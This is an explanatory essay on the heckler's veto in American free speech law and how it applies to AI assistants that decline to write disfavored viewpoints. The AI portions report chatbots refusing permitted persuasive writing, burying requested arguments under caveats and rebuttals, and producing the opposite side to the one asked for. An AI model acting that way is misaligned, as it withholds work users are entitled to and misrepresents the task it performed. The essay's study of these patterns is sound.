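# The heckler's veto and how AI assistants treat disfavored viewpoints

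## What is a heckler's veto, and how does the idea reach AI assistants?

A heckler's veto is the silencing of a speaker because of an audience's hostile reaction, actual or expected. The term is used in American free speech law, usually for cases in which a speaker on the street angers a crowd and a police officer has to decide whom to remove. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini raise a related problem. When asked to write out an unpopular opinion, they sometimes decline or do so only after a string of warnings, and people disagree about whether that is sound judgement or the suppression of a viewpoint.

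In *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2024) asked five chatbots to write a Facebook post arguing that women's sport should admit transgender women, and another arguing that it should not. Four of them (ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Inflection's Pi and AI21 Labs' chatbot) wrote the post in favor and declined to write the one against. The fifth, Anthropic's Claude 2, declined both.

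The two researchers work at The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University. They put each request to each chatbot once, in January 2024, and call their evidence anecdotal. Companies have since replaced all of these models. When Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with more prompts in *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI Models*, Anthropic's model complied with 73% of them, up from 36%, and Google's with 91%, up from 46%. The lopsided 2024 pair therefore illustrates the problem but is a poor guide to how assistants behave now.

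The view that all five chatbots declined to argue had wide support. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama cite a 2023 Gallup poll in which 69% of Americans thought transgender athletes should play only on teams that match their birth gender, and 26% thought the opposite. A disfavored viewpoint, meaning a position that most people, an influential group or a government dislikes, can therefore be a majority opinion, and it can be true or false.

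### Speaker, crowd and officer

The legal idea involves three parties: a speaker, an audience hostile to the speech, and an authority with the power to silence the speaker. Gutterman's *Feiner and the Heckler's Veto* describes a 1949 incident with all three. Irving Feiner, a student, was on a soapbox in Syracuse, New York, insulting politicians and calling for civil rights, when a man in the crowd told the police that he would pull Feiner down if they did not. The police arrested Feiner.

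Such an arrest is a heckler's veto only if the officer made it because of the crowd's anger. If he had arrested Feiner for picking pockets, it would not have been one. Anyone who alleges a heckler's veto is therefore making a claim about why someone silenced a speaker, and that reason is often harder to observe than the silencing.

People also use the phrase for a crowd that drowns a speaker out. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Heckler's Veto*, a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, separates this second sense from the first, because only the first involves government and so only the first can violate the First Amendment, which is the part of the US Constitution that protects speech from government. PEN America's *What is a Heckler's Veto?* extends the first sense to cover a university that cancels a talk because it expects a bad reaction. This broader sense is the relevant one for AI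 assistants, because a crowd can't drown out a conversation in a chat window.

Harry Kalven Jr., who taught at the University of Chicago, coined the term in *The Negro and the First Amendment* (1965), a book based on lectures he gave in Ohio in April 1964 about the civil rights movement's effect on First Amendment law. He seems to have written "heckler veto", according to a thread on the American Dialect Society's mailing list, but the possessive form became standard. The Supreme Court cited his discussion a year after the book was published.

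In the First Amendment Encyclopedia, political scientist Patrick Schmidt describes the concern that if the threat of disorder is enough to end a speech, opponents have a reason to threaten disorder instead of answering the argument. He also acknowledges that the authorities have a stronger practical case for removing the speaker when the crowd is larger and the speaker is harder to protect. The article *The Heckler's Veto Today* finds the idea's meaning, status and scope "surprisingly far from clear" after more than half a century of use.

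### Restricting a subject and restricting an opinion

Free speech lawyers distinguish rules that depend on what speech is about from rules that depend on which side it takes. If a city bans all leaflets about elections from its parks, the rule is content-based. If it bans only leaflets critical of the mayor, the rule is viewpoint-based, which American courts consider worse because the government is favoring one side. Both differ from a rule about time or place, such as a ban on loudspeakers after ten at night.

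In January 2024, chatbots behaved in ways that resemble each of these. Claude 2 declined all eighteen Facebook posts that Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama requested, on every side of every issue, yet it answered all ten questions of the form "Some people argue X. What are their arguments?" Its refusals depended on the kind of writing requested, not the opinion expressed. Gemini, ChatGPT and Pi declined the posts for both sides of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, which looks like a restriction on a subject. The same three chatbots wrote posts for only one side on transgender athletes, abortion and the origin of Covid-19. On abortion, they would argue against prohibition but not for it. On Covid-19, they would argue that the virus did not leak from a Chinese laboratory but not that it did.

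A chatbot's stated reason can make it harder to tell whether it is refusing a subject or a viewpoint. In one refusal that Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt (2024) collected, Pi said it could not write anything that "takes a stand on controversial historical or political issues". That reason is based on subject, but if Pi had applied it evenly, it would also have refused to write the post in favor of transgender women's participation, which it wrote.

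Refusing to discuss a subject can also favor one side. In the 2025 test, the only models that refused even to list arguments were DeepSeek's and Alibaba's, both Chinese, and all their refusals concerned topics sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre or the treatment of the Uyghurs. A rule against discussing Tiananmen at all is content-based on its face, but it would suit one side of the dispute much better than the other.

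### A legal right and a wider principle

The First Amendment restrains government, and the companies behind the main assistants are private. People can still object to what these companies do by appealing to a principle of open discussion that is broader than the legal right. The Volokh Conspiracy describes a similar case, in which a private university cancels a lecture because protesters have threatened an attack. The cancellation doesn't violate the Constitution, but the blogger considers it inconsistent with academic freedom.

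Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt take this approach with AI. They accept that human rights treaties do not bind AI providers, which may lawfully adopt restrictive policies. They appeal instead to what they call a free speech culture, and they measure companies against Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects the freedom to "seek, receive and impart" information. Because Article 19 covers receiving information, a user who only wanted to read the case against a policy also has grounds for complaint if an assistant won't provide it.

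With an AI assistant, the user takes the speaker's place, and the company that trains and runs the assistant has the authority's power to stop the speech. The hostile audience could be almost anyone who might object, including readers of the finished post, campaigners, journalists, or a government. In an example involving governments, the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* found that widely used models are less likely to criticize regimes that restrict free expression. The hostile audience has usually seen nothing when the assistant refuses, so any veto is based on a guess about how it would react.

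The analogy is also imperfect because the officer in Syracuse did not write Feiner's speech, whereas an assistant composes the words. Its maker is therefore more like a ghostwriter, and few people think a ghostwriter must take every commission. But a ghostwriter serves a handful of clients, while a single decision about an assistant's behavior affects everyone who uses it.

### How an assistant's behavior takes shape

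A language model is a program that produces text by predicting one word after another. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the model over a vast body of text and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, billions of times to reduce its prediction errors. The model learns grammar and general knowledge this way, but it also picks up the text's imbalances. If a view is rare in the text, or appears there mostly in the words of its critics, the model may have trouble stating it well.

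Developers then fine-tune the model on example requests paired with good answers. Next, in reinforcement learning, human raters or other models compare or score the model's answers, and training pushes it toward the kind that score well. If raters keep marking down answers that make them uncomfortable, the model can learn to avoid a topic without anyone writing a rule against it. Developers also write rules about sensitive or prohibited material and train the model to follow them.

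More layers, including system prompts and filters, surround the finished model. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the company places before the user's words, usually hidden from the user. Changing it alters the assistant's behavior at once, with no retraining. Greene and Shapiro (2025), in *Measuring Free Expression in Generative AI Tools*, recall that in 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa unprompted after a change to its system prompt. Filters are separate programs that check the user's request or the assistant's answer. Because of these layers, the same model can behave differently depending on how it is accessed. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude through the developers' interface, which has few added layers, and through the public chat window, where a company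 can add filters and system prompts.

An outsider can sometimes rule out one layer as the source of a refusal. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama ran their 28 prompts through the filter OpenAI offers developers for checking content against its policies. The filter flagged one prompt, while ChatGPT had declined eight, so most of those refusals probably came from the model's training or its instructions.

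Greene and Shapiro think the large commercial models are pretrained on similar text, and infer that differences in what the models will write must come mainly from choices the companies make afterwards. That is plausible, but outsiders can't check how similar the text is. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues looked at eight companies and found that none had meaningfully disclosed its training data.

### From full help to refusal

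An assistant asked for the essay against transgender women's participation may write it as well as it can, decline, or do something in between, and much of the disagreement concerns the responses in between. The assistant may add caveats or counterarguments that weaken the position the user asked to see stated. It may put the opposing case first and present the requested one late and briefly. Or it may leave out an argument, such as the one from physical advantage. Omission is the hardest of these to notice, because a reader who has never met the argument will not know it is missing.

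Pi gave an answer in the middle range when asked why some people oppose transgender women's participation in women's tournaments. It used 55 words to give the reasons and 92 to argue that they were wrong, and it opened with the claim that such arguments are "usually based on inaccurate information about transgender people". Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama counted the answer as acceptable because it included the reasons. They add that a stricter standard would have made the chatbots' results worse.

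Greene and Shapiro call outright refusal "hard moderation" and use "soft moderation" for anything that shapes the output without blocking it. They measured one soft form, in which a user asks for a post against a proposition and receives one in favor. They took questions from news headlines across 19 issues and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judge which side each answer took. They found no refusals, but when they asked for posts answering "no", GPT and DeepSeek each produced a post answering "yes" 22% of the time.

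It is unclear how to count a swap, in which a chatbot gives an answer that contradicts the request. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama saw something similar in a sixth chatbot, Cohere's Coral, and excluded its results as unreliable because they thought it was muddled. The 2025 test counted such answers as refusals. A reader comparing refusal rates from two sources needs to know which convention each one used.

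Some refusals give no reason, such as Gemini's "I'm unable to help you with that", while others include a judgement. Zappavigna (2025), in *'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'*, studied the language chatbots use to turn down requests they treat as unsafe, and found that the refusals open with an apology and then tend to make the matter sound more serious. The user who asked for a school debate speech may be left thinking they did something improper.

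### One refusal, two readings

The Advocate's *'Gays Against Groomers' Outraged ChatGPT Refuses to Generate Anti-Transgender Content* reports a refusal that the group and the magazine saw in opposite ways. Gays Against Groomers had asked ChatGPT for material criticizing gender-affirming health care for transgender people, and it published a screenshot of the exchange as a cause for outrage. Neither side disputed what ChatGPT had done, but The Advocate, a magazine for gay and transgender readers, saw the chatbot as declining to produce content hostile to transgender people.

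Each reading has some merit. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt, who criticize the refusals, acknowledge that a provider may want to protect its reputation and, because its customers are worldwide, avoid text that offends people in any one region. They also see a case for making contentious posts a little harder to mass-produce if that keeps social media less polarized. They weigh these reasons against the user's autonomy and the effect on people who learn that a machine their neighbors use treats their opinion as unfit to write down.

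The wording of a refusal rarely shows why an AI assistant refused. The company might have trained it to decline the request because the text could help someone do harm, because the evidence runs against the claim, or because the company expected complaints. The refusal might also be an unintended result of how raters scored some other topic. Only the expectation of complaints fits the pattern of a heckler's veto, but all four causes can produce the same polite sentence. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes the policies behind refusals as opaque and frequently changing, so a correct explanation may become wrong within months.

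## When may officials stop a speaker because the audience is hostile?

When police remove a speaker, they usually give a respectable reason, such as keeping the peace, and a court has to decide whether that reason is good enough. American courts have heard such cases since the 1940s, involving police forces, cities and counties, all of which the First Amendment binds. The Supreme Court has never set out a single test, but its decisions lean strongly towards the speaker. Under them, officials should first try to protect the speaker and control anyone who threatens violence, and they may stop the speech only if that fails. The Court took some time to reach this position, and it has never overruled the main decision that conflicts with it.

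### Two early cases

In February 1946, Arthur Terminiello, a suspended Catholic priest, spoke to more than 800 people in a Chicago auditorium while about a thousand protesters gathered outside. The protesters threw bricks and bottles, broke about 28 windows and tried to force the doors. The police arrested about 17 of them. Inside, Terminiello called his opponents "slimy scum" and denounced Jews, communists and the Roosevelt administration. The city prosecuted him for breach of the peace. A jury found him guilty, and he was fined $100.

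The U.S. Supreme Court reversed Terminiello's conviction by five votes to four in *Terminiello v. Chicago* (1949). The trial judge had told jurors they could convict him if his speech stirred the public to anger or invited dispute. Justice William O. Douglas wrote for the majority that inviting dispute is one of the purposes of free speech. He wrote that government may punish speech only if it is likely to produce a clear and present danger of a serious evil, well beyond "public inconvenience, annoyance, or unrest". The Court overturned the verdict because the jury might have convicted Terminiello merely for making people angry.

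The Court decided only that the judge's instruction was wrong, though Terminiello's lawyer had never objected to it. The First Amendment Encyclopedia calls this the landmark heckler's veto case, but Chief Justice Fred Vinson pointed out in dissent that the majority had not decided the central question of whether violence by people outside the hall, who did not hear the speech, could justify convicting the speaker inside.

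Justice Robert Jackson's dissent is the best-known argument for giving the police more discretion. He thought the majority had treated a riot as a debate. Terminiello could reach the hall, speak and get away only because officers held back the mob, and Jackson asked whether society would keep providing that protection if it had no say over behavior that endangered the officers. He warned that the Court might turn the Bill of Rights into "a suicide pact". Reason's *'The Constitution Is Not a Suicide Pact'* treats the phrase as a meme that has since undermined civil liberties. Jackson's own position was more careful than the phrase suggests. He wrote that he would not silence every fascist and communist speaker even if he could do so with the stroke of a pen, and he did not defend officials who invoke public order in bad faith to censor speech.

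In *Feiner v. New York* (1951), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the disorderly conduct conviction and thirty-day sentence of Irving Feiner, a student whom police had pulled off a soapbox in Syracuse. He had been speaking through a loudspeaker for over half an hour to 75 or 80 people, black and white, some of whom spilled into the street. After one man threatened to remove him, an officer told Feiner three times in four or five minutes to get down, and then arrested him. The vote was 6–3, but Justice Felix Frankfurter agreed only with the result, so just five justices endorsed the reasoning.

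Vinson's reasoning contains two explanations that fit together badly. He first wrote that the police had arrested Feiner because of the reaction to his speech, not its content, and he relied on the state courts' finding that the officers had no wish to suppress Feiner's views. He then wrote that Feiner had gone beyond persuasion and undertaken "incitement to riot". A speaker whose opponents are about to attack him is in a very different position from one who is urging his supporters to attack somebody else. The evidence that Feiner had urged violence was also weak. The officers testified that he told black listeners to "rise up in arms" for equal rights. Other witnesses remembered him asking people to walk "arm in arm" to a meeting at a hotel, and neither officer mentioned arms until the prosecutor asked leading questions.

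Justice Hugo Black set out these problems in a dissent that has become more influential than the decision. The one man who threatened Feiner had his wife and two small children with him and, as far as the record showed, never got close enough to carry out the threat. Some muttering and shoving is normal when people discuss politics outdoors. Black argued that even if the danger had been real, the police "first must make all reasonable efforts to protect" Feiner, if necessary by arresting the man who threatened him. The officers had not tried to quiet the crowd, clear a path on the sidewalk or warn the man. Black predicted that the police could now silence an unpopular speaker as soon as "the customary hostility to his views develops".

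### The civil rights demonstrations

Black's prediction was first seriously tested in the South. On March 2, 1961, 187 black high school and college students walked in small groups around the grounds of the South Carolina State House, carrying placards with messages such as "Down with segregation". Two or three hundred people gathered to watch. The city manager of Columbia recognized some of the onlookers as "possible trouble makers" but admitted that they had done nothing. He gave the students fifteen minutes to leave, and when they stayed and sang hymns and "The Star-Spangled Banner", the police arrested them all. Their sentences ranged from a $10 fine or five days in jail to a $100 fine or thirty days in jail.

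In *Edwards v. South Carolina* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the students' convictions, 8–1. Justice Potter Stewart called the facts "a far cry" from Feiner's case, because nobody had threatened violence and there were plenty of police. In his view, the evidence showed only that the students' opinions were unpopular enough to attract a crowd and require police protection. He wrote that "this would be a different case" if the students had broken a traffic law or a reasonable rule about the grounds' opening hours.

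Justice Tom Clark, the only dissenter, thought the onlookers were "undoubtedly" hostile and that the city manager might have averted a catastrophe. He wrote that making the police wait for a riot was like keeping the doctor out until the patient dies. He also quoted Frankfurter's 1951 opinion, which said that police do not always have to act against the crowd, "whatever its size and temper", instead of the speaker. Clark and Stewart disagreed at least as much about how dangerous the crowd was as about the law. A rule that depends on an official's forecast of violence will often lead to such disagreements.

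*Cox v. Louisiana* (1965) involved a much larger demonstration. About 2,000 black students marched to a courthouse in Baton Rouge where the authorities were holding others who had picketed segregated lunch counters. They lined a sidewalk 101 feet away, as the police had instructed. When a speech by their leader, the Reverend B. Elton Cox, drew grumbling from white onlookers, the police ordered the demonstrators to leave and then dispersed them with tear gas. They arrested Cox the next day.

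In *Cox v. Louisiana*, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed Cox's conviction for breach of the peace (the First Amendment Encyclopedia records the vote as 7–2). According to Shapiro, Justice Arthur Goldberg saw no threat of violence in Cox's conduct and thought the police could handle the white onlookers if they turned dangerous. The Court also objected that Baton Rouge allowed some street assemblies at its own discretion, although Louisiana law appeared to ban them all. Such discretion lets officials choose whose speech to permit.

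In *Gregory v. Chicago* (1969), the Court overturned the disorderly conduct convictions of a group of civil rights marchers, even though onlookers had been threatening disorder. According to Horley's *Rethinking the Heckler's Veto After Charlottesville* (2018), the marchers' only arguably disorderly act was refusing a police order to disband. In 1951 Vinson had held Feiner's "deliberate defiance" of the police against him, so by 1969 the Court was treating this kind of disobedience quite differently.

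*Feiner* has not been overruled, but people disagree about how much authority it still has. Horley reports that no later case has followed it in upholding a speaker's conviction and that some authorities doubt it is still good law. Gutterman counts only 27 citations by the Supreme Court, the last in 1972, but adds that lower courts have drawn support from it when considering the limits of disorderly conduct.

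### Urging violence and provoking it

Harry Kalven, who coined the term "heckler's veto", observed that a speaker can threaten the peace in two ways. He can incite listeners to commit violence, or he can irritate them until they respond with it. The law on incitement comes from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). A Ku Klux Klan leader had appeared on film making vague threats of "revengeance" against the government, and Ohio convicted him under a statute against advocating violence as a means of political reform. The Court struck the statute down. As Horley sets out the test, government may punish someone for advocating force or lawbreaking only if

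- the speech is directed to inciting or producing lawless action,
- that action is imminent, and
- the speech is likely to produce it.

Whether officials may stop a speaker depends largely on whether lawbreaking is imminent. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the Court protected an antiwar protester who shouted that the crowd would take the street "later", because he had named no definite time. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware Co.* (1982), a civil rights activist told supporters that anyone caught breaking a boycott of white-owned shops would get a broken neck. The Court protected that speech too, because in its view the activist had not authorized or directly threatened violence, and the speech had not set off any.

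The *Brandenburg* test makes speakers answerable for what they try to get their listeners to do. A speaker whose opponents attack him has not normally urged them to do so, so the test does not apply to him. It would probably also have protected Feiner from the charge of incitement. Even in the police account, his call to "rise up in arms" for equal rights named no target or time, and Justice Black thought it "clearly rhetorical".

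A separate exception lets officials punish speakers for provocation, but little of it remains. In *Chaplinsky v. New Hampshire* (1942), the Court upheld the conviction of a man who had called an official a "damned Fascist". It held that the First Amendment does not protect "fighting words", meaning words that injure someone just by being spoken or tend to cause an immediate breach of the peace. In *Cohen v. California* (1971), the Court confined this category to direct personal insults aimed at an individual and read *Feiner* as covering only speakers who intentionally provoke a hostile group. According to Horley, the Court has not upheld a fighting-words conviction since *Chaplinsky*.

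### Acting on a forecast

The police in Syracuse and Baton Rouge were responding to a crowd in front of them, but officials sometimes act earlier, on a prediction of how a crowd will behave. An AI company must also rely on prediction when it decides how its assistant should handle an unpopular opinion. In the late 1970s, the village of Skokie, Illinois, home to many Holocaust survivors, tried to stop a neo-Nazi group from demonstrating with swastikas. According to the Jack Miller Center's *National Socialist Party of America v. Skokie*, the Illinois Supreme Court reluctantly decided that an expected hostile audience could not justify banning the symbol in advance. Residents who did not want to see it had to avoid it, if they could do so without unreasonable inconvenience.

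*Forsyth County v. Nationalist Movement* is the most useful precedent for thinking about AI assistants because the government in that case put a price on speaking rather than trying to stop anyone from doing it. Gillman, Graber and Whittington, in a text of the same name, trace the dispute to a 1987 civil rights march through a rural and overwhelmingly white county in Georgia. A much larger crowd of counter-demonstrators turned violent, and the police shut the march down. The marchers returned a week later with far more people and far more police, and this time they finished. The policing was extremely expensive, though the state paid for most of it.

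The county then adopted an ordinance requiring a fee of up to $1,000 for a parade permit, which an administrator could adjust to cover the expected cost of keeping order. Two years later the Nationalist Movement, a white supremacist group, applied to march against the new holiday for Martin Luther King Jr. The county asked for $100, mostly for paperwork, and the group sued. An affiliate of the group had been in the hostile crowd in 1987 and had added to the cost of policing, which the ordinance might have charged to the group's opponents.

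In *Forsyth County, Georgia v. Nationalist Movement* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the county's permit-fee ordinance, 5–4, for two reasons. First, the administrator could decide how much to charge, or whether to charge at all, without following any standard, explaining the decision or facing review. Second, the fee depended on the content of the speech. To estimate the cost of security, the administrator had to examine the message, predict how the public would respond and work out how many officers would be needed. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that people with views "unpopular with bottle throwers" might have to pay more for their permits.

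The county argued that it needed the money to pay for police. Blackmun agreed that this was an important responsibility but held that it could not justify a fee based on content. Even an official with no opinion about the march would have to charge the speaker more if the crowd was likely to be hostile to the message. The majority also held that the size of the fee was irrelevant. Neither the $1,000 cap nor a much lower one could have saved the ordinance, because the fee would still have depended on the content of the speech.

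Chief Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting for four justices, relied on *Cox v. New Hampshire* (1941), in which the Court had unanimously upheld a parade fee of up to $300 that varied with the size of the parade. He also objected that nothing in the record showed Forsyth County would base its fees on the size of an opposing crowd, and he would have sent the case back for a hearing. That objection has some force, because the $100 fee seems to have had little to do with hostility. The majority, however, judged the ordinance by what it allowed rather than how the county had applied it to this group. Rehnquist's reliance on *Cox* is less convincing. A large parade costs more to police than a small one whatever its message, but a fee based on hostility makes an unpopular march more expensive than a popular one of the same size.

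An assistant that attaches the same short caveat to every contested opinion is like a county that charges every speaker the same permit fee. If it adds more caveats or writes a weaker essay when it expects more people to object, it is closer to what Forsyth County's ordinance allowed, which was charging more when officials expected a hostile crowd. The user still gets the essay, but it is worse because of the expected objections. The comparison holds only where those objections are the reason for the difference. An assistant may also add a caveat because a claim is doubtful, and Forsyth County had no comparable reason for varying its fee.

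Security costs still cause conflict at universities. *Forsyth County, Georgia v. The Nationalist Movement*, a page by the campus speech advocacy group FIRE, lists a 2009 report of "huge security fees" for controversial speakers at Berkeley and Colorado. It also lists a September 2025 article arguing that colleges must not respond to the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk by burdening speaking events.

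### Protecting the speaker first

*Bible Believers v. Wayne County* (2015) tested the duty to protect on much harder facts than Feiner's. In 2012 a group of evangelical Christians went to the Arab International Festival in Dearborn, Michigan, with shirts and banners that had slogans such as "Turn or Burn". Religion Clause (2015) reports that one of them carried a severed pig's head on a spike, believing it would frighten Muslims. Some people in the crowd, which was mostly Muslim and included many adolescents, pelted the group with water bottles.

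NRPA's *Bible Believers Target Arab Festival*, written for park managers before the final ruling, reports that sheriff's officers told the group's leader they would cite him for disorderly conduct if he did not leave, adding, "look at your people here. This is crazy!" They then escorted the group out after it had preached for less than an hour. The officers had not ignored the disorder altogether, since they arrested or cited several people at the festival. Religion Clause reports that they also ticketed the preachers, but NRPA writes that no member of the group received a citation at the festival itself.

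The group sued, and a divided full bench of the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in its favor. Judge Eric Clay, joined in full by seven other judges, found that the sheriff's office had "effectuated a heckler's veto". According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, the ruling shows that speakers keep their constitutional protection when their views are unpopular, and that officials should not go along with a heckler's veto. The speakers had come to give offense and the crowd had become violent, but neither fact justified removing the speakers. Unlike a Supreme Court decision, an appeals court's decision does not bind the whole country.

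Horley cites the legal scholar Erwin Chemerinsky for the general rule that the police must make reasonable efforts to control the hecklers and protect the speaker, and may stop the speech only if controlling the crowd is impossible and a breach of the peace is imminent. Black proposed roughly the same rule in 1951. Horley cautions that lawyers have inferred the rule from the outcomes of a series of cases, since no Supreme Court decision after *Feiner* has directly addressed when officials may shut down speech for security. Even when the police may stop the speech, a treatise that Horley cites recommends taking a peaceful speaker to safety without arresting or charging him.

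The rule also reduces the need for courts to guess at officers' motives. In *Feiner*, the majority accepted that the officers were honestly worried about a fight, and that largely decided the case. Black looked instead at what the officers had tried before they acted against the speaker, which a court can usually establish from the evidence. Officers with good intentions can still fail that test, as can officers who are using public order as a pretext.

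### Is provocation too well protected?

Horley wrote his essay as a law student at the University of Virginia, after the "Unite the Right" rally in Charlottesville on August 12, 2017. White nationalists and counterprotesters, some carrying shields, sticks and guns, fought in the streets for about an hour before the police declared an unlawful assembly. After the crowds dispersed, a man drove a car into pedestrians, killing Heather Heyer and injuring nineteen others.

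Horley objects that *Brandenburg* sets a clear limit on speakers who urge violence, while the law places almost no limit on those who provoke it. He proposes a matching test that would let officials stop speech directed to provoking imminent violence and likely to produce it. His example is a neo-Nazi group that enters a neighborhood of Holocaust survivors and taunts them with the crimes they suffered, which might make even peaceful people lose control. Under his test, the police could stop the taunting as well as hold back the residents.

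He thinks the test would not have changed the court order that allowed the Charlottesville rally to go ahead. The city had revoked the organizer's permit but not the counterprotesters' permits, which suggested that it was acting against the organizer's message. But the police might have stepped in as soon as the two armed groups faced each other and began trading insults.

The main difficulty, as Horley acknowledges, is intent, since few speakers want to be attacked. He suggests that courts could require only that the speaker knew violence would follow, or could drop the intent requirement and consider only imminence and likelihood. But those two elements depend heavily on the audience. The more readily a group resorts to violence, the more easily it could use the test to silence its opponents. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's concern about rewarding threats predates the essay by years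 but applies directly to this version of the proposal. *Brandenburg* carries less of that risk because it depends on what the speaker was trying to make listeners do, which hostile listeners don't control. The lopsidedness that bothers Horley may therefore be justified.

Charlottesville is also a doubtful reason for changing the law of speech. Horley writes that the police reportedly did not intervene as the two sides confronted each other in front of the park. Many participants' physical conduct appears to have been disorderly under Virginia law regardless of what they shouted, and the state's unlawful-assembly statute did not require officers to wait for a crime. Horley replies that a clear standard would give the police the confidence to act sooner. That may be true, but orders to separate the groups and arrest people swinging sticks might have done the same without giving the police new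 power to restrict speech.

His example of the survivors is harder to answer. The speakers know exactly what they are doing, and requiring the police to protect them until the last possible moment places a heavy burden on the residents. Kalven thought the problem "a genuine puzzle either way it is decided". A version of Horley's test that required proof of intent would cover such a case without giving much power to violent audiences, but by his own reasoning, prosecutors and police could seldom meet that requirement.

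## What does free speech law ask of AI companies and of governments that press them?

The First Amendment restrains only government, so a user whose chatbot declines to write an unpopular essay has no constitutional claim against the company that runs it. But the amendment applies to an official who presses the company to change its chatbot's answers. Since 2025, federal and state officials in the United States have pressed AI companies several times, usually in the name of accuracy or neutrality.

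### Why a company may refuse

Lawyers call conduct attributable to government *state action*. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), two producers complained that a private nonprofit, which New York City had chosen to run public-access television channels, had suspended them over a film criticizing the nonprofit. The Supreme Court held, 5–4, that the nonprofit's conduct was not state action, because private bodies have also traditionally provided a place for other people's speech.

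The companies behind the main chatbots are further from government than that nonprofit was. No city chose them to provide a public service, and no law requires them to accept everyone, as New York's rules required of the channels. The Court said a private body can still count as a state actor in some cases, such as when it performs a function that only government has traditionally performed or when government compels it to act. A company that declines to write an essay on its own initiative fits neither description. If an official forced it to decline, the user might have a claim, though probably against the official.

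The company may have First Amendment rights of its own. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that platforms make "expressive choices" when they decide which posts to display and in what order, and that it is not government's job to decide "the right balance of private expression" and correct what it thinks biased. If a state cannot order Facebook to rebalance its feed, it probably cannot order an AI company to write essays for both sides of the dispute over transgender athletes.

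*Moody* is a weaker precedent than it may seem. The Court sent both cases back, without striking down either law, because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. Three justices regarded Kagan's discussion of feeds as nonbinding. Her reasoning also concerned companies that apply written standards to other people's posts. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, asked in a separate opinion whether any human has made an expressive choice when a platform lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful.

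In *Free to Speak, Not to Listen*, a 2026 essay for the American Philosophical Association's blog, the philosopher Étienne Brown applies Kagan's reasoning to chatbots. He thinks that training a model to refer suicidal users to professional help is at least as expressive as adopting rules for moderating posts, but he doubts that either is clearly expressive. On the usual account, conduct is expressive if someone intends it to convey a particular message and the audience would recognize that message. Few users would find a message in a policy against spam. American courts require less. In a 1995 case about who could march in a Boston parade, the Supreme Court held that speech can be protected without a "narrow, succinctly articulable message".

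### Is a chatbot's answer speech?

A company's design choices might be expressive even if nobody is speaking when the chatbot answers a particular question. In *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, the Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein (2024) starts from the premise that a chatbot has no more constitutional rights than a toaster. He then imagines the law "No bot may speak ill of the president". If only the bot's rights counted, this law would be valid. Sunstein calls that conclusion abhorrent and, to avoid it, looks for people whose rights the law would violate.

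Sunstein finds free speech rights among the people who use AI to speak. A user who asks a chatbot for a speech against the president and then delivers it is using the chatbot as an instrument, much as a photographer uses editing software. The company might be a speaker too, but he thinks this argument weakens as a system acts more independently of its makers. He writes that if the government silenced Frankenstein's monster, it probably would not violate Dr. Frankenstein's rights.

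Sunstein's other argument is about listeners and relies on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972). The attorney general had refused a visa to Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist whom American professors had invited to speak. As a foreigner outside the country, Mandel had no First Amendment right to enter, but the Court accepted that the professors had a First Amendment interest in hearing him. Sunstein infers that government must justify any restriction on speech that people want to hear, even if the source of the speech has no rights. By this reasoning, a law requiring a toy Magic Eight Ball to give only positive answers about the president would be unconstitutional.

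But the professors lost. The Court held that the attorney general needed only a "facially legitimate and bona fide" reason for excluding a foreigner. Sunstein reasonably attributes that result to the government's unusual power over its borders, but his main precedent still recognized a listener's right without enforcing it. He is also less confident in his argument's conclusion in his abstract, where he lists as unanswered whether the First Amendment protects people who want to read something produced by AI.

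Other scholars think it mostly does not. Lawrence Lessig, also at Harvard, argued in a 2021 paper that the First Amendment does not protect "replicants", his term for systems whose particular statements nobody could plausibly trace to an earlier human decision. The law professor Peter Salib argued more broadly in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that a video game conveys something its designers had in mind, whereas a company designs a general chatbot to produce almost any idea, including many that neither the company nor the user has thought of or would endorse. On this view, a chatbot's answers are not its maker's speech, just as a child's remarks are not a parent's.

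Salib's argument is strongest when a user asks an open question and weakest when the user asks for a defense of a stated position. Someone who requests a post against transgender women competing in women's sport has already chosen the message and wants help with the words. A government ban on the post would restrict that person's speech in a fairly ordinary sense. A user who asks which president was the worst supplies no opinion, so a challenge to government interference would have to rest on the company's rights or on the user's right to hear the answer.

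The best-known ruling on whether a chatbot's output is speech under the First Amendment came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company, which runs the companion chatbot service Character.AI, after her fourteen-year-old son died by suicide following months of conversations with one of its chatbots. The company argued that the First Amendment barred the suit. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case go ahead. She agreed that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. In her view, the company had not explained why words that a language model strings together should qualify.

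Conway did not rule out that the output was speech, and a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts. Garcia agreed to settle with Character Technologies and Google, another defendant, in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision. The case also concerned harm to a child rather than government hostility to an opinion. A court could well allow a negligence suit like Garcia's and still strike down Sunstein's hypothetical law about the president.

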